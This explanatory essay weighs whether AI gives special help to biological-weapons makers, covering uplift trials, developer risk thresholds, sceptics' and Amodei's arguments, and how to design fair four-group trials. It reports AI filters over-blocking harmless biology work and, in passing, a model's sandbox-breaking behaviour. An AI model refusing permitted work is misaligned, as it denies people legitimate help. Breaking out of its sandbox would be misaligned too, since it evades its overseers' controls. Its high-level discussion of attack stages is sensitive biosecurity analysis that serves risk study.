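# Is AI a special danger for biological weapons? The claim and how to test it

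## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, including scientific papers and textbooks. They answer questions and give instructions in ordinary language. The best-known products built on them are ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, biosecurity researchers and LLM developers have warned that these models could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a pathogen or toxin used to cause harm.

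It is less obvious why this help should count as special. A model that explains cell culture (growing living cells outside the body) to a student explains it to anyone who asks, and it also helps people draft contracts and debug software. If it makes everyone somewhat better at everything, would-be weapon-makers benefit too, but that alone does not show that the technology gives them a particular advantage. A special danger requires something more, and people who warn of one mean at least five different things by it.

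### Terms

Knowledge is *dual-use* when people can use it for both good and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that began with components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. AI abilities that advance biology, such as predicting chemical reactions or guiding experiments, could also help people recreate biological threats, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

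Developers have trouble separating harmless biology requests from dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Claude Fable 5 model blocks by about 85%, because its filters were stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A later version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor in early testing. It still blocks most biology research tasks, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), though organisations can apply for a less restricted version. The amount of legitimate work the filters catch suggests that harmless and dangerous requests overlap heavily. This gives some reason to expect that AI helps both kinds of work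 to a similar degree, but doesn't prove it.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have, which are called the *baseline*. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a typical trial, run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores. When the outcome is success or failure, researchers often report a *risk ratio*, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 20 in 100 succeed with a model, the ratio is 2.

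Uplift can also be negative. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who conducted oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, points out in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help are badly placed to notice when its advice is wrong.

What a test measures depends on its baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into general use. A control group in a trial today may have a search engine that puts AI-written summaries above its results, unless the researchers switch them off. Comparing a model with 2021 tools measures everything AI has added since then, while comparing it with today's internet measures only what a chatbot adds to a web that already contains AI output. The related term *marginal risk* means the risk that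 a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

*Disproportionate uplift* is uplift on harmful biological tasks that exceeds uplift on comparable harmless ones. To measure it, researchers need a *matched benign task*, which is harmless but has the same length, difficulty and mix of skills as the harmful one. They rarely use the harmful task itself in a laboratory. According to Hindustan Times, making weapon components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Participants instead work on a *proxy task*, a safe task that needs similar skills, and the result applies to the harmful task only to the extent that the skills are similar.

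Much of the argument turns on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and that is hard to write down. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates three kinds:

- Somatic knowledge sits in the hands, like the muscle memory of using a pipette. He expects AI assistants to leave it largely untouched.
- Weak tacit knowledge covers small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has documented well but that somebody could put into words.
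- Communal knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise.

A model that gives tailored instructions and draws on many disciplines might supply the last two. The distinction matters most for a *novice*, a study participant with little or no training in the relevant science. Each study sets its own limit on how much training a novice can have, and OpenAI's policy counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

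An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so users can also remove its safeguards. A *biological design tool* is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences and structures, that helps design proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink, who introduced the term, argues that LLMs mainly let more people use existing capabilities, whereas design tools mainly extend what skilled people can do. Design tools are hard for non-specialists to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes getting lost in the output of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. Such tools may become easier to use as chatbots become able to run them for people.

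### From intention to attack

Someone who carries out a biological attack has to want to do it, settle on a plan, obtain materials and a place to work, produce a working agent, make enough of it, keep it stable and deliver it, all without getting caught. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so how much help with one stage matters depends on the chance of completing the others. If a person has a 10% chance of producing an agent and a 1% chance of managing everything else, doubling the first figure raises the overall chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Most evaluations cover design and production in a laboratory, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. Intention may matter as much as skill, since American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical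 sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Those who worry about AI reply that few people have had both the motive and the expertise, and that making expertise easier to get would enlarge that group.

### Five meanings of "special"

The claim that AI poses a special biological danger can mean any of the following:

1. AI adds more than earlier general technologies, such as web search, did.
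2. AI helps with harmful biology more than with comparable harmless work.
3. AI helps biological misuse more than other misuse, such as cyberattacks.
4. AI helps equally across the board, but the harm at stake in biology is larger.
5. AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Trials with an internet-only control group directly compare AI with web search. There are good reasons to expect a difference. Sandbrink observes that an LLM, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, adapt the result to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its policy, closely tracking a danger only if the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using existing tools alone. Even a clear advantage for AI over web search in virology would not show that biology is special,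 because the advantage may be just as large in other subjects, such as tax law.

Taken most literally, the claim is that AI helps more with harmful biology than with harmless biology, and a control group with only internet access is not enough to test that. Researchers would have to measure uplift on both a harmful task (or a proxy for it) and a matched benign task. If AI doubles the success rate on both, its help with the harmful task is real and possibly alarming, but no greater than its help with ordinary biology. AI gives weapon-makers a disproportionate advantage if it doubles success on the harmful task but raises success on the benign one by only a tenth. Where nobody has measured both, studies of AI in ordinary scientific work offer a rougher comparison.

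The best way to compare biological misuse with other misuse would be to give similar people the same model and measure uplift on biological, cyber and other harmful tasks. Records of what malicious users do with models would also help. The companies' own rankings are a poor substitute. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities alongside cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and keeps nuclear and radiological dangers on a lower-priority research list. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest danger level in cybersecurity. This counts against the idea that biology leads every other kind of misuse, but does not refute it, because the cyber and biological levels are not measured on the same scale.

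The same uplift from AI can be more dangerous when the crime it helps with could kill more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the yearly chance of success for two crimes from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. One crime would kill ten people and the other a million. The expected toll rises by one death a century for the first crime and by 1,000 deaths a year for the second. Some pathogens spread from person to person, which is why Sandbrink thinks biological risks may exceed chemical ones, and OpenAI gives its biological tests priority over its chemical tests, citing severity. Testing this claim requires evidence from the history of epidemics, models of how disease spreads and estimates of how often people attempt attacks. An uplift trial provides only one of the inputs. The claim is also more about biology than about AI, since it would apply equally to a better textbook.

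Defenders use the same models. OpenAI lists countermeasures, diagnostics and novel therapies among the uses it wants to support. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that being able to counter pandemics of known viruses is also the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled ones. Judging whether AI helps attackers or defenders more requires knowing how much it speeds up vaccines, detection and the screening of DNA orders, how much it speeds up an attack, and whether the defences would be ready first. A vaccine design protects nobody until a manufacturer has made the vaccine and people have received it, so defenders could still be slower even if AI helped both sides equally with design.

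### How the concern took shape

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) described an early and influential demonstration in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three to four non-scientist students and instructors each had an hour to try to get several chatbots, including GPT-4, to walk them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined ways someone might obtain them. The paper concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

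The exercise cannot support that conclusion. It had no control group, as Sandbrink pointed out the same month, so nobody can say how far the students would have got in an hour of ordinary searching. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the session, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate, and they had already heard experts discuss biological risk. The exercise included no laboratory work and no harmless task for comparison. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records, and conceded that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which agents could cause one. The class did show that chatbots of the time would discuss such matters with beginners, often without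 refusing.

Two years later, the developers began to act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In internal tests, the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models, according to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In June OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level in biology, and Google tightened its precautions the same year. According to the Hindustan Times, all three companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than finding that the models would help. OpenAI itself acknowledged that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test and cannot definitively predict real misuse.

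### What the developers' levels mean

These companies make if-then commitments, which means that they introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sets out this principle. The levels have names that recur throughout the debate.

OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry means that a model can give a novice enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a *known* biological or chemical threat. The company's framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. The higher level, "Critical", is for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, or that could itself carry out the whole process of making a threat when connected to laboratory equipment. This wording dates from April 2025 and may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting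 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework.

Anthropic draws a similar line between known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. OpenAI's High level mentions only creating weapons, not deploying them. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treats its stronger models as if they do as a precaution, so the label doesn't prove that a model can provide this help. Neither High nor CB-1 involves comparing this help with the help a model gives to harmless work, so a model could reach either level while helping vaccine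 researchers far more than weapon makers.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a different kind of user. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it, from designing an agent through to deploying it, in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to track the threat more closely, and has judged that every model it has released since falls short, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it.

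## Arguments for and against treating AI as special

Few people on either side of this debate deny that AI could give a would-be attacker some help. They disagree about how much that help matters and whether it differs in kind from the help attackers have had from earlier technologies. The sceptics include scholars of biological weapons and computer scientists who regard AI as an ordinary technology. The most prominent person on the other side is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

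### "The information is already public"

The usual objection in 2023 and 2024 was that LLMs are trained on published text, which anyone can find with a search engine, so an attacker learns nothing new from them. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "much, if not all" of the dual-use knowledge in a chatbot's answers is available to anyone with above-average search skills. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology took the same view in January 2024.

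*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) checked this objection against the published studies. It found four in which people used LLMs to plan a biological attack. Three of these included a comparison with internet access alone, and none of the three showed a statistically significant gain from adding a model, although Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail for outsiders to judge it. The paper concluded that the LLMs of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk above what the internet already allowed.

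That is weaker support than it sounds. Researchers cannot tell a statistically insignificant result apart from chance, and a study with 45 participants, like one of the three, can easily miss a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues called the research immature, said that their findings did not cover future models, and wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk altogether.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei denies that the information was ever all public. He writes that genomes are freely available, but that Google cannot supply certain key steps or a great deal of practical know-how. He says LLMs already went beyond Google on some parts of the process by the end of 2023. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that LLMs might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

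One can also accept that everything is public and still expect a model to help. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and hunting, probably in vain, for the pieces. A medical library holds most of what a junior doctor needs to know, but the doctor still benefits from asking a senior colleague. The objection therefore shows only that a model has no secrets to reveal. Experiments are needed to measure how much it helps someone who could have searched instead.

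### "The real obstacles are in the laboratory"

A second objection applies even if models are excellent sources of information. Peppin and colleagues argue that the chance of a successful attack stays low because the hardest steps require materials, equipment and practical skill, while a chatbot provides only information. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

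Lentzos and colleagues add a reason specific to biology. Nuclear weapons depend on materials with predictable physical properties, whereas living organisms evolve and react to small differences in handling. Working with them takes long trial and error, so Lentzos and colleagues consider handling skill a greater barrier than obtaining a pathogen. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire this kind of skill through hands-on mentorship, not through any amount of reading. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2024, when it judged that its o1 models posed limited risk because making a biological threat takes laboratory skills that the models could not replace. Within a year, it expected its next models to reach its "High" level.

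SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak answered the objection in October 2026 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can pick up routine bench work in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. As evidence that basic competence is common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022. That is more than four times the 30,000 people in the estimate that Peppin and colleagues cite, though earning a degree takes much less skill than carrying out the whole process.

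This reply weakens the reassurance, but it gives little support to the claim that AI is special. If a beginner can learn the basic skills in a few weeks from ordinary courses and videos, then AI isn't what makes those skills accessible. AI would matter most in the middle of the range, when a learner has followed the instructions, something has gone wrong and they have no experienced colleague to ask. Jia and colleagues leave the question of whether AI helps there to a later article. In the most relevant laboratory trial so far, according to War on the Rocks, access to LLMs made no difference to novices' overall success.

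The barriers may also change. Lalitha Sundaram, writing for the University of Cambridge's engineering biology site, agrees that moving from design to physical testing is a serious bottleneck. But she notes that biologists are trying to standardise and automate laboratory work for good reasons, such as safety and reproducibility, and that this could reduce the need for practical skill. Access to materials is a barrier only if someone controls it. Amodei points out that no US federal rule requires companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for pathogens, and cites a study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that screening should have stopped.

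### "Every enabling technology has helped attackers"

The most general objection concerns what kind of technology AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. LLMs are general-purpose tools, so bioterrorists will probably find some use for them, as people in most fields do.
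2. The same was true of the internet, where information about biological weapons is widely available.
3. Measures that work against bioterrorism in general, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, also work against bioterrorists who use AI.
4. So bioterrorism is no more "an AI risk" than it is an internet risk, and society should defend against it at the points where people buy materials and DNA companies screen orders.

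Lentzos and colleagues place AI in a series of technologies that follows genetic engineering and gene synthesis. Both were dual-use, and biological attacks remained rare after they arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives historical examples of governments overreacting to a new technology and of governments changing course because of one. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption because criminals would use it, then retreated, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Dynamite is a less comfortable precedent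 because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the terrorism that followed its invention led to a lasting expansion of federal surveillance.

The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who considers AI abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect. Unpredictability is a reason to test models carefully, but it doesn't show that the abilities which emerge will favour attackers. A more direct problem with the claim that existing defences are enough is that people have been protected partly because few know how to carry out a biological attack. Nobody designed this protection and no agency maintains it, and an AI that tutored people well would remove it. The remaining defences would still work, but they might not be enough if more people attempted attacks. Screening DNA orders makes sense on either view, and Amodei supports making it mandatory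 in addition to safeguards on models.

Some of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification for restrictions that are based on anticipated harm and apply to toolmakers instead of attackers. Amodei considers the possible harm so large that waiting for proof would be reckless. The two sides could look at the same measurement of uplift and recommend different policies.

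### "The treaties judge purpose, not tools"

International law does not treat weapons developed with AI as a special category. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention define what they prohibit by its purpose, under the "general purpose criterion". As Sundaram says, the use of AI therefore doesn't affect whether the conventions apply. Developing a biological weapon breaks the first treaty whether the developer used an LLM or a textbook. A sceptic could add that singling out AI is as unnecessary in policy as it is in law.

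Sundaram does not take that further step, and it doesn't follow, because defining an offence in law doesn't determine how often people will be able to commit it. Murder is a crime whatever the weapon, yet many countries license guns and not kitchen knives. The treaty organisations themselves pay attention to tools for this reason. The secretariat of the chemical weapons treaty, for example, is examining the effects of AI.

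### A tutor that answers follow-up questions

One argument for treating AI as special builds on Sandbrink's contrast between an LLM and a search engine. A model that takes follow-up questions does much of what a human tutor does, including helping a beginner work out what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that such tailored advice can reduce the expertise someone needs. Amodei compares it to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, except that the support might last for weeks or months.

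The critics doubt how well AI can teach. Lentzos and colleagues objected in 2024 that LLMs get things wrong and oversimplify complex relationships. That objection is somewhat weaker now because models have improved a great deal. Those improvements have done less to weaken Olvera's point about mentorship, because a chatbot still can't feel what a student's hands are doing. The *International AI Safety Report* itself says there is substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, partly because of the material barriers.

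An excellent AI tutor would help people learn any subject, so the argument supports the claim that AI adds more than web search did, but not that it helps weapons work more than other work.

### Separating skill from motive

Amodei's best-known argument starts from the premise that mass killing requires both the ability and the wish to do it, and that the two rarely occur together. He thinks they may even be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill indiscriminately tend to lack the skill and the patience. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would break the correlation that has kept people safe, because it would give the skill to anyone, including "malicious (but otherwise average) people".

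Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill to make a biological weapon and 1,000 want to kill on a mass scale. The expected number of people with both skill and motive would be 0.1 if the two were unrelated, but 0.01 if skilled people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive. Suppose AI then gives the skill to one adult in a hundred, regardless of motive. The number of skilled people rises roughly a hundredfold, to about a million, while the expected number with both skill and motive rises from 0.01 to about ten, a thousandfold increase.

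In this example AI helps everyone equally, but it enlarges the dangerous group ten times as much as it enlarges the skilled population. The extra factor of ten comes entirely from the broken correlation. Amodei's argument is therefore unusual, because under it AI could be special without giving disproportionate uplift on the task itself.

The argument depends on two assumptions, both disputed. The first is that AI helps the unskilled most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, but the direction is uncertain. Filippa Lentzos now takes the opposite view to Amodei and regards well-resourced organisations and states as the most serious current concern, because AI amplifies the expertise they already have, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report on an analysis in the Guardian. If she is right, AI mainly strengthens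 people who were already capable, and skill still correlates with harmlessness among individuals.

The second assumption is that malicious people will use the help AI offers. Amodei calls the possibility that they won't the best objection to his position and says that he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and lacks the military style that appeals to many violent people. It might also take months of guided work, which demands more patience than most disturbed individuals have. In the example above, if people with the motive were ten times less likely than others to finish the work, the group with both skill and motive would reach one person instead of ten. The group would then grow a hundredfold, no more than the number of skilled people generally, so the disproportion would disappear.

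Amodei thinks this is "very flimsy protection". He argues that ideologically driven terrorists have shown they can be patient, and that even an extremely rare motive only has to appear once. Others give more weight to how few attacks there have been despite the many trained biologists. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* claims that public debate makes AI-enabled weapons seem nearer than practitioners believe they are, partly because advocacy groups have an incentive to dwell on the worst cases. That may be true, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the article also says that the people who understand the risks best don't write about them in public.

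Amodei says the argument applies beyond biology, wherever great destruction is possible but currently takes a high level of skill and discipline. He needs a further premise about the size of the harm to explain why biology should come first.

### A pandemic spreads beyond its starting point

That premise is that an infectious agent can spread without further effort from the attacker, whereas a bomb does its damage where it explodes. Defenders have to detect the agent and then organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. Amodei concludes that attackers have a built-in advantage in biology, and that the same amount of AI help is therefore more dangerous there than elsewhere. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, some on a large scale, but he considers them much less likely to kill people and thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

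Narayanan and Kapoor would judge each field by its balance between attack and defence, and their essay warns that restricting AI could deprive defenders of useful tools, such as better screening for dangerous DNA sequences. Much of their optimism comes from software, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find and fix weaknesses first. That reasoning fits biology poorly, because nobody can update a population's immune systems overnight the way a company can update its software. The War on the Rocks article is more hopeful because it predicts that AI biology tools will deliver cures before harms. It also argues that their peaceful uses are so valuable that any decision to restrain the technology must take them into account.

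The severity argument is limited because the agents that could kill millions appear harder to produce than those attackers have used. By Amodei's own account, none of the well-known attacks by skilled individuals and groups used a contagious agent, because even those people couldn't make or obtain one. An estimate that uses a pandemic's death toll therefore also needs the chance of success with a contagious agent, rather than with a crude poison, and the amount by which AI changes that chance.

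### The consistency challenge

Biosecurity researchers sometimes ask sceptics whether they would bet that LLMs will have almost no effect on drug development or general biological research over the next decade and, if not, what makes weapons research different. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher made a related point, telling the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

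The challenge is that AI will substantially speed up beneficial biology, and harmful biology draws on largely the same knowledge, skills and equipment, so AI will speed up harmful biology too. The claim of overlap has good support. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that the materials and technology for the two kinds of work often coincide. Narayanan and Kapoor, although sceptics, also support the claim by arguing that whether a capability is harmful depends on context which the model often lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. If harmless and harmful requests look alike, a model that is good at one will usually be good at the other.

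The challenge works well against anyone who says that AI will cure cancer but is useless to a poisoner. The more careful sceptics do not hold both views. Peppin and colleagues doubt both the benefits and the dangers. They cite studies in which structures predicted by AlphaFold worked less well for drug design than structures determined by experiment, and infer that biological design tools are also of limited use for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some bioterrorists to find LLMs useful, but deny that this calls for treating AI differently from the internet.

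Anyone who accepts both premises of the challenge should accept that AI provides uplift, but the challenge cannot show that the uplift is disproportionate. It assumes that vaccines and weapons require the same skills, and the more the two kinds of work have in common, the more reason there is to expect AI to help them equally.

Establishing disproportionate uplift requires showing that some difference between legitimate and harmful work makes AI more useful for harm. A legitimate drug company has to reorganise its work around a new tool and get its products through clinical trials, which slows the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A person working in secret also has no colleagues to consult, so might gain more from AI. But that person can't easily buy supplies, has nobody to check the model's mistakes and must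 get past safeguards that a vaccine researcher meets less often. Reasoning alone isn't enough to determine whether these differences make AI more useful for harm overall.

### Small gains along a chain

An attack is a series of steps that must all succeed, so the effects of modest help at each step can multiply. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If AI raises each chance 1.4-fold, to 70%, the overall chance rises to 34.3%, a risk ratio of about 2.7. A claim that AI doubles or triples the likelihood of success may therefore rest on quite small improvements to the individual steps.

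This is a legitimate concern, since a study of one step could find a gain too small to worry about and miss the combined effect. But the same arithmetic applies to other projects. The table uses the same invented chances and adds an attack with a fourth step that succeeds 1% of the time, with or without AI.

| Project | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Highest possible success |
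|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: three aided steps | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 | 100% |
| Attack: three aided steps and one unaided step | 0.125% | 0.343% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Harmless project: three aided steps | 12.5% | 34.3% | 2.7 | 100% |
| Harmless project: six aided steps | 1.6% | 11.8% | 7.5 | 100% |

The step that AI doesn't help with leaves the risk ratio at 2.7 but limits the attack's overall chance of success to 1%, however good AI becomes at the other three steps. The ratio alone doesn't show this limit, which is one reason Peppin and colleagues want researchers to analyse the whole chain instead of testing a model's biological knowledge in isolation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) does part of this analysis by mapping the abilities of ESM3, a family of biological AI tools, to particular steps in the chain. The limit would rise if, for instance,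 automated laboratories made the fourth step easier.

Improvements at each step compound in harmless projects just as they do in attacks, and projects with more steps gain more. Developing a vaccine, for example, involves many steps that can fail. If AI raised the chance of success by the same factor at each of six vaccine steps as at each of the attacker's three, the vaccine team's overall chance would rise 7.5-fold and the attacker's only 2.7-fold, even though the technology has no bias towards either.

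Compounding can also magnify a real bias. If AI improved each of three harmful steps 1.6-fold and each of three matched harmless steps 1.4-fold, the overall gains would be about 4.1-fold and 2.7-fold. The harmful project's gain would be one-seventh larger at each step and almost half larger overall.

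## How a fair test would be designed

Only an experiment can show whether AI helps people more with harmful steps than with matched harmless ones. Researchers usually run simpler trials, which test whether AI helps people with a harmful task at all.

### The usual trial has two groups

Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, then give both groups the same task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 novices in a working laboratory.

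Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better with computers than people who don't. A researcher who compared users with non-users could mistake the effects of those traits for an effect of the model. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads the traits roughly evenly between them.

Some people in the AI group will barely use the model. Researchers normally still count them in that group, because dropping them would leave only the keener users on one side of the comparison. A two-group trial therefore measures the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

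Nobody in such a trial attempts a harmless task, so the trial cannot show whether AI helps weapon-makers more than, less than or as much as it helps vaccine researchers.

### Testing disproportion takes four groups

To test disproportion, researchers have to add a matched benign task and assign people at random to one of four groups:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proxy | Group A | Group B |
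| Matched benign task | Group C | Group D |

The uplift on the proxy is B's success rate divided by A's, and the uplift on the benign task is D's success rate divided by C's. The quantity of interest is one uplift divided by the other:

disproportion = (B ÷ A) ÷ (D ÷ C)

A value of 1 means AI helps equally with both tasks. A value above 1 means it helps more with the harmful task, and a value below 1 means it helps more with the benign one.

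A four-group trial uses the same kind of participants, models, time limits and pay throughout. It would take less effort to divide the uplift from a published trial of a harmful proxy by the uplift from a published study of ordinary laboratory work, but the two studies would probably differ in their models, time limits and pay. If one also recruited students and the other professional scientists, the result might reflect the difference between students and scientists more than the difference between weapons and medicines.

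The benign task is difficult to choose because LLMs learn from text, so they are likely to give more help with a procedure that thousands of web pages describe than with an obscure one, even if the two are equally long and hard. If that difference is an accident of which tasks the researchers picked, they should choose a benign task that is documented about as well as the harmful one. But if harmful work is always less well documented, because scientists avoid publishing the details, the difference is part of what the trial is meant to measure and should stay.

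Using several pairs of tasks makes it less likely that one odd pair decides the result. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Some interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks, so that each team wouldn't have to invent its own.

### The answer depends on the scale

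The formula above uses risk ratios, but researchers can also express uplift in other ways. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as these invented results show:

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proxy | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Matched benign task | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 20 |
| Proxy uplift ÷ benign uplift | | | 1.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

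The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. AI raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4 on the proxy task and from 2/3 to 3/2 on the benign task, a 2.25-fold increase in both cases.

The same trial therefore supports three different conclusions. AI helps misuse more when measured by risk ratios, helps both tasks equally when measured by odds ratios, and helps the benign task twice as much as misuse when measured by percentage points. All three calculations are correct, so anyone who chose the scale after seeing the results could also choose the conclusion.

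Percentage points show how many extra successes to expect from every hundred attempts. Risk ratios suit projects with many steps, where gains compound, but they have a ceiling that depends on the starting success rate. If 40% of people can do a task unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because success cannot go above 100%, whereas a task that starts at 10% could reach a ratio of 10. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, but few people understand them intuitively.

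Which task shows the larger uplift depends on the scale because the two tasks start from different success rates. Suppose instead that both start at 10%, and that AI raises success to 20% on the misuse proxy and 15% on the benign task. The risk ratios are then 2.0 and 1.5, the odds ratios are 2.25 and about 1.6, and the gains are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the uplift is larger for the proxy on all three scales. When the starting rates are equal, the task with the higher success rate with AI has the larger uplift on every scale, though how much larger can still depend on the scale.

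Researchers should therefore choose the scale before the trial begins. They should also test both tasks on people without AI and adjust the difficulty until similar shares succeed at each. Matching the difficulty can go wrong because people are bad at guessing how hard laboratory work will be for beginners. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of their internet group to finish the core tasks, but only about a third of that share did. Publishing the raw success rates of all four groups lets readers calculate the result on the other scales.

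### How many people a trial needs

Small trials often miss real effects. Suppose that AI raises success from 5% to 10%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (the trial's *power*) at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two groups, and the last bracket contains the difference the researchers hope to see. Two groups of 430 make 860 people. In the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110, and only three had more than 1,000 participants.

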